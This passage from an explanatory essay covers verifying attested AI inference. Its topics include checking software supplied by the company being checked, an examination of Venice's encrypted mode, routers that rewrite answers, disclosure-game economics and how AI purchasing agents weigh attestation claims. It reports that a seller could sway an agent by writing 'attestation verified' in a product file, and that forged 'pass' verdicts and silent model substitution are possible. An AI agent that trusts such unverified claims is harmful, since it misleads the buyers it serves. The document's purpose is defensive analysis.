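A working app wouldn't have protected WhatsApp users from the settings flaw, because the attestation would have passed. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* describes a similar flaw that researchers found at Apple. The flaw, since fixed, let a tampered test server produce the same attestation result as a clean one.

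A user who relies on someone else's review should also check what it covered. Trail of Bits tested how Meta built its system. Apple (2026) publishes a report, with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, on Apple's controls over the system that provisions its servers. Neither kind of review measures a model's error rates.

### When the seller supplies the checking app

In all four services, the company being checked also supplies the software that checks it. If our seller did this, it could give the buyer an app that shows a green tick beside every verdict, including passes the seller typed itself.

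The circle matters less when the user already depends on the company. A dishonest Apple could read a message on the phone before encrypting it, so an iPhone owner has to trust Apple anyway. The check still protects that owner from an intruder or a rogue employee in the data centre. Our buyer wants protection from the seller itself, which a check that relies on the seller's honesty can't provide.

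How far users can trust the checking software also depends on how it reaches them. Many people usually receive the same version of an app, and outsiders can examine it. But a browser downloads a web page again on each visit, so a provider could serve dishonest checking code to one visitor and honest code to everyone else. A browser extension can make this harder, as with Code Verify, which Meta released in 2022 to check the code of WhatsApp's web page against a hash held by another company, Cloudflare. Meta also wrote the extension, but it published the source code.

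Our buyer would do better with a checking program from someone with no stake in the sale. Cohere, for example, uses Intel as an outside verifier and lets customers check with open-source tools. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, adds that Cohere plans to open its whole serving stack to auditors, but found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only at start-up.

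*Is private inference real yet?* is a public website that tests several providers every day. In its May 2026 results, only one of the 22 models listed passed all the automated checks required for its type of service. Some failures came from timeouts or models that no longer existed. The site's overall verdicts also depend on matters it can't test automatically, such as hidden access and control over upgrades. Tinfoil got one of the better verdicts even though every automated test of its models failed that day.

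Independent verifiers can also omit checks. The site warns that a tool it relies on reads tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures. *Private inference*, a page from another provider, Chutes, tells customers not to call evidence a cryptographic attestation unless validation has run. A buyer choosing a checking program should ask whether it validates the evidence or only reads the fields.

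### A check of Venice in August 2026

Venice, an AI service with an encrypted mode, advises customers in its documentation to compare the measurements themselves rather than rely on the server's own reply of "verified: true". Bednar (2026) examines the service in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*.

Bednar wrote a program that runs on the user's computer and encrypts each prompt to a key in an Intel TDX attestation. A gateway inside an enclave operated by Phala decrypts the prompt and passes it to an attested router, which passes it to a GPU server. The user sees the gateway's attestation directly but relies on the gateway's code to check the router. Bednar confirmed the chain through the second hop.

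He also found several things that the attestation didn't settle:

- The gateway used a development image and built its program at start-up from a stored cache, so the measurement didn't pin down the exact code.
- Someone may have added a key that gives remote control of the enclave, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone did.
- The measured settings allowed logs that could expose parts of failed requests.
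- The gateway recorded its check of the next machine but didn't stop if the check failed.
- The measurements left out the serving software and the model's weights.

For our buyer, the missing weights are the most serious gap. Phala had promoted its partnership with Venice by claiming that attestation proves nobody has tampered with the AI model. With the set-up Bednar found, a seller could replace the 3/7 reviewer with one that passes everything without changing the measurements.

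Bednar still considers the evidence substantially better than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. That seems right for someone who wants privacy, but a reader who wants to know which model wrote a report learns much less from it.

The user's own tool may also do only part of the verification. *venice-e2ee-proxy 0.1.1*, a package with the same name as Bednar's program, doesn't include full cryptographic verification of Intel's and NVIDIA's evidence. If the user's policy requires that verification, the package refuses to continue, which is much safer than continuing without it.

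A simple check can catch a substitution. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that on 5 May 2026, a client that compared the model in use with the one requested detected a service silently running a Qwen model in place of a DeepSeek one. A provider could pass this check by lying about the model's name, so comparing a hash of the weights would be a stronger test.

### The path between the enclave and the reader

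An answer can also change after it leaves the model. Many programs reach AI models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read and rewrite everything sent in either direction. A dishonest router could change a "fail" verdict on one of our seller's products to a "pass". A router can also alter only the requests that meet some condition, so an auditor who sends a limited set of test requests may see nothing wrong.

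Xie and colleagues' router, AEGIS, runs the code that handles the text in an enclave and leaves billing and account management outside. A small program on the user's machine sends nothing until it has verified the enclave's measurement. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, plus 12 milliseconds to open each session.

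Checking before sending is essential for privacy, because a secret can't be taken back if the check fails afterwards. It also helps an AI agent that acts on the beginning of a response before the rest arrives. Our buyer has no secret to protect and may read the verdict a week later, so checking it when it arrives is enough. AEGIS alone wouldn't help this buyer, because it protects a live session and leaves no portable receipt, although Xie and colleagues say that a builder could add one.

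AEGIS also assumes the provider and its model are trustworthy. If the seller runs the model and writes "pass" in place of the model's answer, the router will deliver that word unaltered.

### What people do when a security sign disappears

A check protects the reader only if a failure changes what happens next. Studies of older security indicators suggest that a warning or a missing badge often isn't enough to change what people do.

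In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do online banking tasks while signs of a secure connection disappeared one by one. Nobody withheld a password when the browser's signs of encryption were gone. The researchers then removed the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real site. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

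*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment in Google's Chrome browser. At the time, Chrome showed a company's verified name beside the web address if the company had bought a special certificate. Removing the name did not change most measures of user behaviour, and Chrome took it out of the address bar that year.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance labels, which describe an image's origin and edits, often made participants doubt deceptive images. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, it sometimes led them to disbelieve honest ones. Participants also confused the label's reliability with the image's.

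None of these experiments tested attestation, and a buyer spending a lot of money may be more careful than someone checking a bank balance. But suppose our seller types "pass" for the 40 products that failed and omits the receipts. If buyers were as inattentive as those 25 bank customers, about 37 of the 40 would sell. Software should therefore withhold a verdict that fails its check instead of showing it with a warning.

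The confusion that Feng and colleagues found could also arise when the check succeeds. With the 3/7 reviewer, only half of the products that pass are good, but a buyer might take a green tick to mean that the product is good. Displaying the certified pass rates, or the chance that a passed product is good, would be more informative than a tick.

### How far a few careful users protect the rest

Perhaps most buyers don't need to check. If a share c of users verify their answers and the seller can't tell who they are, the chance that at least one of them receives one of n altered answers is

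1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| Altered answers | Chance of detection if 1% of users verify | Chance of detection if 0.1% verify |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 98.2% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

The first row shows our seller changing every fail to a pass for 100 products. A seller who does this once will probably get away with it, but one who does it for 1,000 products will almost certainly be caught.

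As with sampled reruns, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the seller. If each forged pass earns $100 unless the buyer verifies it, and 1% of buyers verify, a forgery earns an average of $99 before any penalty. Forgery is then unprofitable only if being caught costs the seller more than $9,900. A loss that large is plausible for a company with a reputation to lose, but not for one that can close and reopen under another name.

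This protection fails if the seller can identify the users who verify, because it can send them genuine answers and alter everyone else's. A seller that deals with named customers may soon learn which ones have a security team. If buyers have to request the evidence separately, the request also reveals who is checking, so the seller can wait for it and alter only the verdicts that nobody asks about. A builder should attach a complete receipt to every verdict, so that buyers can verify it without contacting the seller.

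Hiding the user's identity helps for the same reason. Apple lists "non-targetability" among its core requirements. According to The Hacker News, Google sends requests through relays run by other companies and uses anonymous tokens. NCC Group found that timing could reveal some users' identities under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

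Innocent failures can also hide tampering. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, users verify 1% of them, and 2% of those checks fail because of timeouts or outdated software, for a total of 20 failures. If the seller alters 100 answers, that adds one more failure on average, which nobody is likely to notice. Checking software should therefore distinguish a hash that doesn't match from evidence that didn't arrive.

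A user who catches a forgery also needs to be able to prove it. A buyer who holds a valid receipt for "fail" and an unsigned "pass" message from the seller can refuse the product, but the seller can deny having sent the message. If the seller has to sign every message, the buyer can show others the contradiction.

### When the reader is an AI agent

A buyer might instead delegate the purchase to an AI agent, which could run every check and help review the code. Xie and colleagues limited the code that users must trust in AEGIS to 851 lines, then planted ten violations of the system's security rules. The coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a violation in the clean version. Xie and colleagues treat this as a pilot, not as proof that such audits are complete. A seller would presumably also hide a flaw more carefully than they did.

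Agents are less dependable at deciding what an attestation means. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with the earlier example of an inventor and an investor who negotiate through agents in a TEE. Ten language models played the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each revealed about the invention, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

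| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It was in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone. A passed check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.531. On average, the claim alone raised disclosure about 86% as much as the claim with a passed check.

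The researchers simulated the attestation, and disclosure measures trust only indirectly. But the result suggests that a seller could influence a purchasing agent just by writing "attestation verified" in the product file. Poor instructions can also mislead an agent. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that Venice's published instructions for AI agents left out the standard verification steps, so an agent that followed them would trust the first key it received.

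The builder can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by having ordinary code verify the receipt before the agent reads the verdict. If the check fails, the code withholds the verdict from the agent. The code can also look up the reviewer's certified pass rates and calculate the chance that the product is good, so the agent doesn't have to judge how much weight to give the attestation.

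## What to infer from an attested report and from a missing attestation

Software that calculates the chance that a product is good needs a figure for every report the buyer might receive, and for receiving no report. A seller whose reviewer returned "fail" can leave the verdict out, or type "pass" without attaching a receipt. Any seller could do either, so the buyer should treat both as no report.

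Economists call this a disclosure game. The sender can withhold hard evidence but can't fake it, and the receiver has to decide what to infer when the evidence is missing.

### Why silence can give a seller away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a buyer should take a seller's silence about quality to mean the worst. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) restates the argument with a seller who knows its product's quality and a buyer who chooses how much to order.

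Suppose the certified reviewer gives each product a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail. All five scores are equally common, each score equals the product's true quality, and every seller has an attested score. The buyer orders ten units for each point of quality it expects.

1. If nobody shows a score, the buyer expects the average, 3, and orders 30 units of every product.
2. A seller with a 5 could show it and sell 50 units, and a seller with a 4 could sell 40, so both show their scores.
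3. A silent seller must now have a 1, 2 or 3. The buyer expects a 2 and orders 20 units, so the seller with a 3 does better by showing it.
4. Silence now means a 1 or a 2 and brings an order of 15 units, so the seller with a 2 shows its score.
5. Only sellers with a 1 are left, and the buyer orders 10 units from anyone who stays silent.

This is called unravelling. The buyer ends up knowing every score, although nobody had to disclose one.

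The argument requires that the buyer knows the seller has a score, that showing the score is cheap, and that the buyer is suspicious of silent sellers. If attesting cost as much as the profit on 8 units, a seller with a 2 would keep the profit on 12 units by showing its score and on 15 by staying silent, so sellers with a 1 or 2 would stay silent. If the buyer kept ordering 30 units from silent sellers, only sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their scores.

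Titova and Zhang point out that unravelling can also fail when the buyer has few choices. A buyer who takes one unit whenever it expects at least a 3 would buy from every seller in step 1, so a seller with a 5 would gain nothing by disclosing it.

The steps also assume one score per product. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) reports Milgrom's finding that a seller who has many data points but can reveal only a few always picks the most favourable.

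### When only some sellers can attest

A buyer often can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a result or never had one. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this problem in company accounts and showed that unravelling is incomplete when a manager may have no information to disclose.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, analyse an agent who chooses which evidence to show to someone who then sets a reward. In one example, a professor asks a dean for a raise, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, so the dean can't tell them from those with no evidence and pays every silent professor the average, 50. Professors with bad news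 therefore get 20 more than they are worth, and those with no evidence get 10 less.

Our usual market can't show this effect, because with only 30% good products the buyer refuses an unattested one anyway. Suppose instead that 60% are good, that an attested result reveals quality perfectly, and that a share a of sellers can attest, whatever the quality of their products. A good product then arrives without an attestation only if its seller can't attest. A bad product always does. After silence, the buyer's belief that the product is good is

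0.6(1 − a) / (0.6(1 − a) + 0.4)

| Sellers who can attest | Chance of good after silence | Buyer's response to silence | Products sold per 100 | Buyer's correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | Buys | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 54.5% | Buys | 100 | 60 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | Buys | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 42.9% | Refuses | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 23.1% | Refuses | 48 | 88 |
| 100% | 0% | Refuses | 60 | 100 |

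Until more than a third of sellers can attest, sellers with bad results still sell by staying silent, and the buyer does no better than without attestation. Just past that point, the buyer starts refusing silent sellers, and sales drop from 100 to about 20. Most of the good products then go unsold because their sellers can't attest, but further adoption helps both the buyer and the sellers.

### Whether the buyer should announce a policy

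The table assumes that sellers of good products attest whenever they can. But these sellers don't need to attest if the buyer is buying unattested products. If half of sellers can attest and none does, an unattested product has a 60% chance of being good, so the buyer buys everything and no seller has a reason to start attesting. Even a small cost of attesting would then keep sellers from doing it.

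The buyer can break this pattern by announcing that it will refuse unattested products. Sellers of good products who can attest will then do so, and the buyer's correct decisions will rise from 60 to 70. Sellers can believe the announcement because, once those products carry attestations, the buyer would want to refuse the rest anyway. If only 20% of sellers could attest, the same policy would cut correct decisions from 60 to 52.

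A buyer may not do any better by promising to reward sellers who admit a fail. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004, 2006) studied a receiver who can only accept or reject and a sender who always wants acceptance. According to Hart and colleagues' summary, they found that the best outcome the receiver could get by committing to a policy is also the outcome of some equilibrium without commitment.

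Our buyer meets those conditions. To get sellers to disclose failed results, it would have to buy failed products at least as often as unattested ones. With half of sellers able to attest, 20 bad products would then be shown to have failed, leaving 30 good and 20 bad ones unattested. Buying all the unattested products would add 10 more right purchases than wrong ones, but buying the failed products would add 20 wrong ones. The buyer does better by refusing both groups. An announcement is still useful, because the market might otherwise reach the equilibrium where nobody attests.

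Hart and colleagues prove a stronger result under stricter conditions. The receiver chooses from a continuous range, as the dean does, and has one best choice for any belief. The receiver's payoff keeps falling as the choice moves away from that best one in either direction. Every sender wants the highest reward and can reveal all its evidence. Senders also slightly prefer to reveal the whole truth when doing so doesn't reduce their reward. Every equilibrium that meets these conditions gives both sides the same payoffs as the receiver's best committed policy. In the example, the dean could get professors to reveal bad news only by paying at least as much for it as for silence, which would mean paying a professor worth 30 at least as much as one worth 60.

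*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that the stronger result doesn't extend to a buyer who only says yes or no. Its example is a regulator that approves or rejects aircraft designs. The same difficulty arises in our market when half of sellers can attest. If the buyer refuses silent sellers, a seller with a fail loses nothing by showing it, so even a slight preference for truth is enough to make the seller show it. But if all such sellers showed their fails, 60% of the remaining unattested products would be good, so the buyer would buy them and the sellers would go back to hiding their fails. No equilibrium therefore satisfies the condition. Jiang proposes assuming that the sender is slightly unsure how demanding the receiver is. In our market, hiding a fail then always has some chance of working, so the seller always hides it, as the formula above assumes.

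Some buyers may not want to hold a missing attestation against a seller, out of fairness to those who can't attest. American courts similarly don't hold a defendant's silence against them, but Hart and colleagues argue from their theorem that courts should be free to do so. In our market where half of sellers can attest, a buyer who ignored missing attestations would buy everything and make 60 correct decisions instead of 70. Helping more sellers attest would be fairer and more useful, since correct decisions rise to 88 when 80% can.

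Real people may also be more forthcoming than these models assume. A paper that tested the theory of evidence games found that the receiver's commitment does change outcomes, according to a summary by the consultancy Bates White. Some people dislike lying enough to share bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a receiver who plans for this can evaluate them more accurately. It's unclear how far this applies to a company that uses software to select which receipts to send.

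### When disclosure gives the seller as much as commitment

In the background example, a public commitment to the 3/7 reviewer gave the seller 60 sales. Titova and Zhang ask when a seller could do as well without commitment, by learning the state and then making a statement that must be true but may be vague. For example, the seller can say "good or bad" about any product, but "good" only about a good one.

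They assume that the seller's payoff depends only on what the buyer does, and that the buyer picks from a finite list of actions. The seller can then match its commitment payoff in some equilibrium if and only if at least one of its best committed outcomes meets two conditions:

- The outcome is deterministic, meaning that the buyer always does the same thing in a given state.
- In every state, the seller gets at least as much as it would by proving that state outright.

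Our example, which Titova and Zhang use in its courtroom form, isn't deterministic, because the 3/7 reviewer sells some bad products and not others. For every bad product, a seller choosing its own statements would make whichever statement leads to a sale. The buyer would then stop believing that statement, and the seller could sell only the 30 good products.

The payoff condition can fail too, as in the earlier example with quantities, where a seller with a good product would rather prove its quality than settle for an order of two units.

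Finer information can make up for the lack of commitment. Suppose the reviewer gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and products above 70 are good. The seller proves only that a product scored above 40. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the score. Sixty of every 100 products qualify and half of those are good, so the buyer buys them. A seller whose product scored 39 can't make this claim. The outcome involves no chance, and the seller makes the same 60 sales as with full commitment.

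Titova and Zhang prove that this always works when the buyer makes a yes-or-no choice and the states form a continuous range, which they call a rich state space. With a finite number of states, the seller's best equilibrium falls short by no more than the share of products in a single state. If there are twenty equally common grades, the shortfall is at most 5 sales per 100.

But the theorem describes what the seller can get, and the buyer doesn't have to go along with it. In another equilibrium, the buyer reads each vague claim as the lowest score that fits it. The buyer then takes "above 40" to mean barely above 40, so only sellers who prove a score above 70 make a sale, and the buyer gets all 100 decisions right instead of 70. A claim that covers an odd set of values deserves similar suspicion. In one of Titova and Zhang's examples, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the buyer has three possible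 responses, worth 0, 1 and 3 to the seller. In the outcome that earns the seller the most on average, the seller gets the top response by saying that quality is either between about 0.17 and 0.23 or above about 0.44. The claim is true, but it gets some poor products the same response as much better ones.

Randomness outside the seller's control can replace fine grades. In an extension of the model, each case has a random label, and the sender can make true statements about the label as well as the state. With two possible actions, every best committed outcome is then an equilibrium outcome. The verdict of an attested 3/7 reviewer can serve as the label, since the seller can show a pass for only 3/7 of its bad products. Attestation can therefore restore all 60 sales without a prior promise to disclose, as long as the seller can't draw a second label for the same product.

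### What people did in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested how commitment and verifiability affect what people reveal. The details here come from their 2019 working paper.

The experiment involved 384 students at New York University. An urn held two blue balls and one red, and the computer drew one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a rule linking the ball's colour to a message, then saw the ball and could revise the rule in private. The message came from the announced rule, rather than the revised one, with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. In half of the groups, messages were verifiable, so the sender could only name the true colour or name none. In the others, the sender could also name a wrong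 colour.

Each student played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten. The researchers measured how informative the senders were by correlating the ball's colour with the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means such a receiver would always know the colour, and 0 means the messages wouldn't help.

| Messages | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
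|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. Without commitment, a sender with verifiable messages has to reveal nearly everything, while commitment lets it promise to stay vague. The revisions followed the same pattern. In the 80% groups, the correlation fell from 0.43 under the announced rules to 0.02 after senders saw the ball when messages were unverifiable, and rose from 0.83 to 0.99 when they were verifiable.

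The theory predicts that verifiability should make no difference under full commitment, but the correlation was more than twice as high with verifiable messages. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behave as if they couldn't commit even when they can. The gap remains when they use the receivers' actual guesses, with correlations of 0.68 for verifiable messages and 0.22 for unverifiable ones.

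This gives our buyer a reason to care more about getting evidence the seller can't fake than about getting the seller to announce a rule. But in the experiment, every sender with verifiable messages could prove the colour at no cost, and every receiver knew it, so it doesn't test a market where only some sellers can attest.

Receivers in other experiments have trusted silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious. The senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Fréchette and colleagues also cite field studies in which unravelling failed for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

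Someone who buys industrial machinery may do so too rarely to learn from feedback. Suppose half of sellers can attest and a third of buyers still give an unattested product a 60% chance of being good. Of every 100 products, 70 arrive without an attestation. Those buyers purchase about 23 of the 70, and 13 of those are bad. Many people aren't suspicious enough of a missing attestation, and software would help by showing them "43% chance of good" instead of a blank space.

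### Three questions for the buyer

To estimate a, the probability that a seller with a good product could have attested, the buyer should count every seller who could have done so at a reasonable cost, not just those who have set it up, because a seller who expects a fail has no reason to rent the hardware. If competitors with similar systems attest, or suitable servers are easy to rent, a is close to 1. If a seller normally attests but loses 2% of its receipts to innocent faults, a is 98%, and by the same formula a missing receipt lowers the buyer's belief that the product is good from 60% to 2.9%. The buyer should still ask for the receipt again before refusing, since a seller with a good product can usually supply it.

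A seller with a bad product would have shown the most favourable report in M(bad), the set of reports available to it after any reruns, rehearsals or file edits that the system allows. If the buyer's receipt is in that set, its value as evidence depends on how often sellers of bad products can get one. If the seller left out something it could easily have attested, such as the full context or the exact score, the buyer should assume that the missing part is unfavourable.

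The buyer multiplies the starting odds that the product is good by how many times as likely the report is for a good product as for a bad one. Suppose 60% of products are good, half of sellers can attest, and those sellers run the 3/7 reviewer once per product. The buyer then receives a pass for 50% of good products and 21.4% of bad ones, a ratio of 2.33. This raises the odds from 1.5 to 3.5, which is a 78% chance that the product is good.

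The buyer hears nothing about the other 50% of good products and 78.6% of bad ones, so silence lowers the chance that the product is good to 48.8%. With a perfect reviewer, silence lowered it further, to 42.9%, because no seller of a bad product could show a pass. A lenient reviewer lets some of them show one instead of staying silent. In our original market, where 30% of products are good, the chance with the same lenient reviewer is 50% after a pass and 21% after silence.
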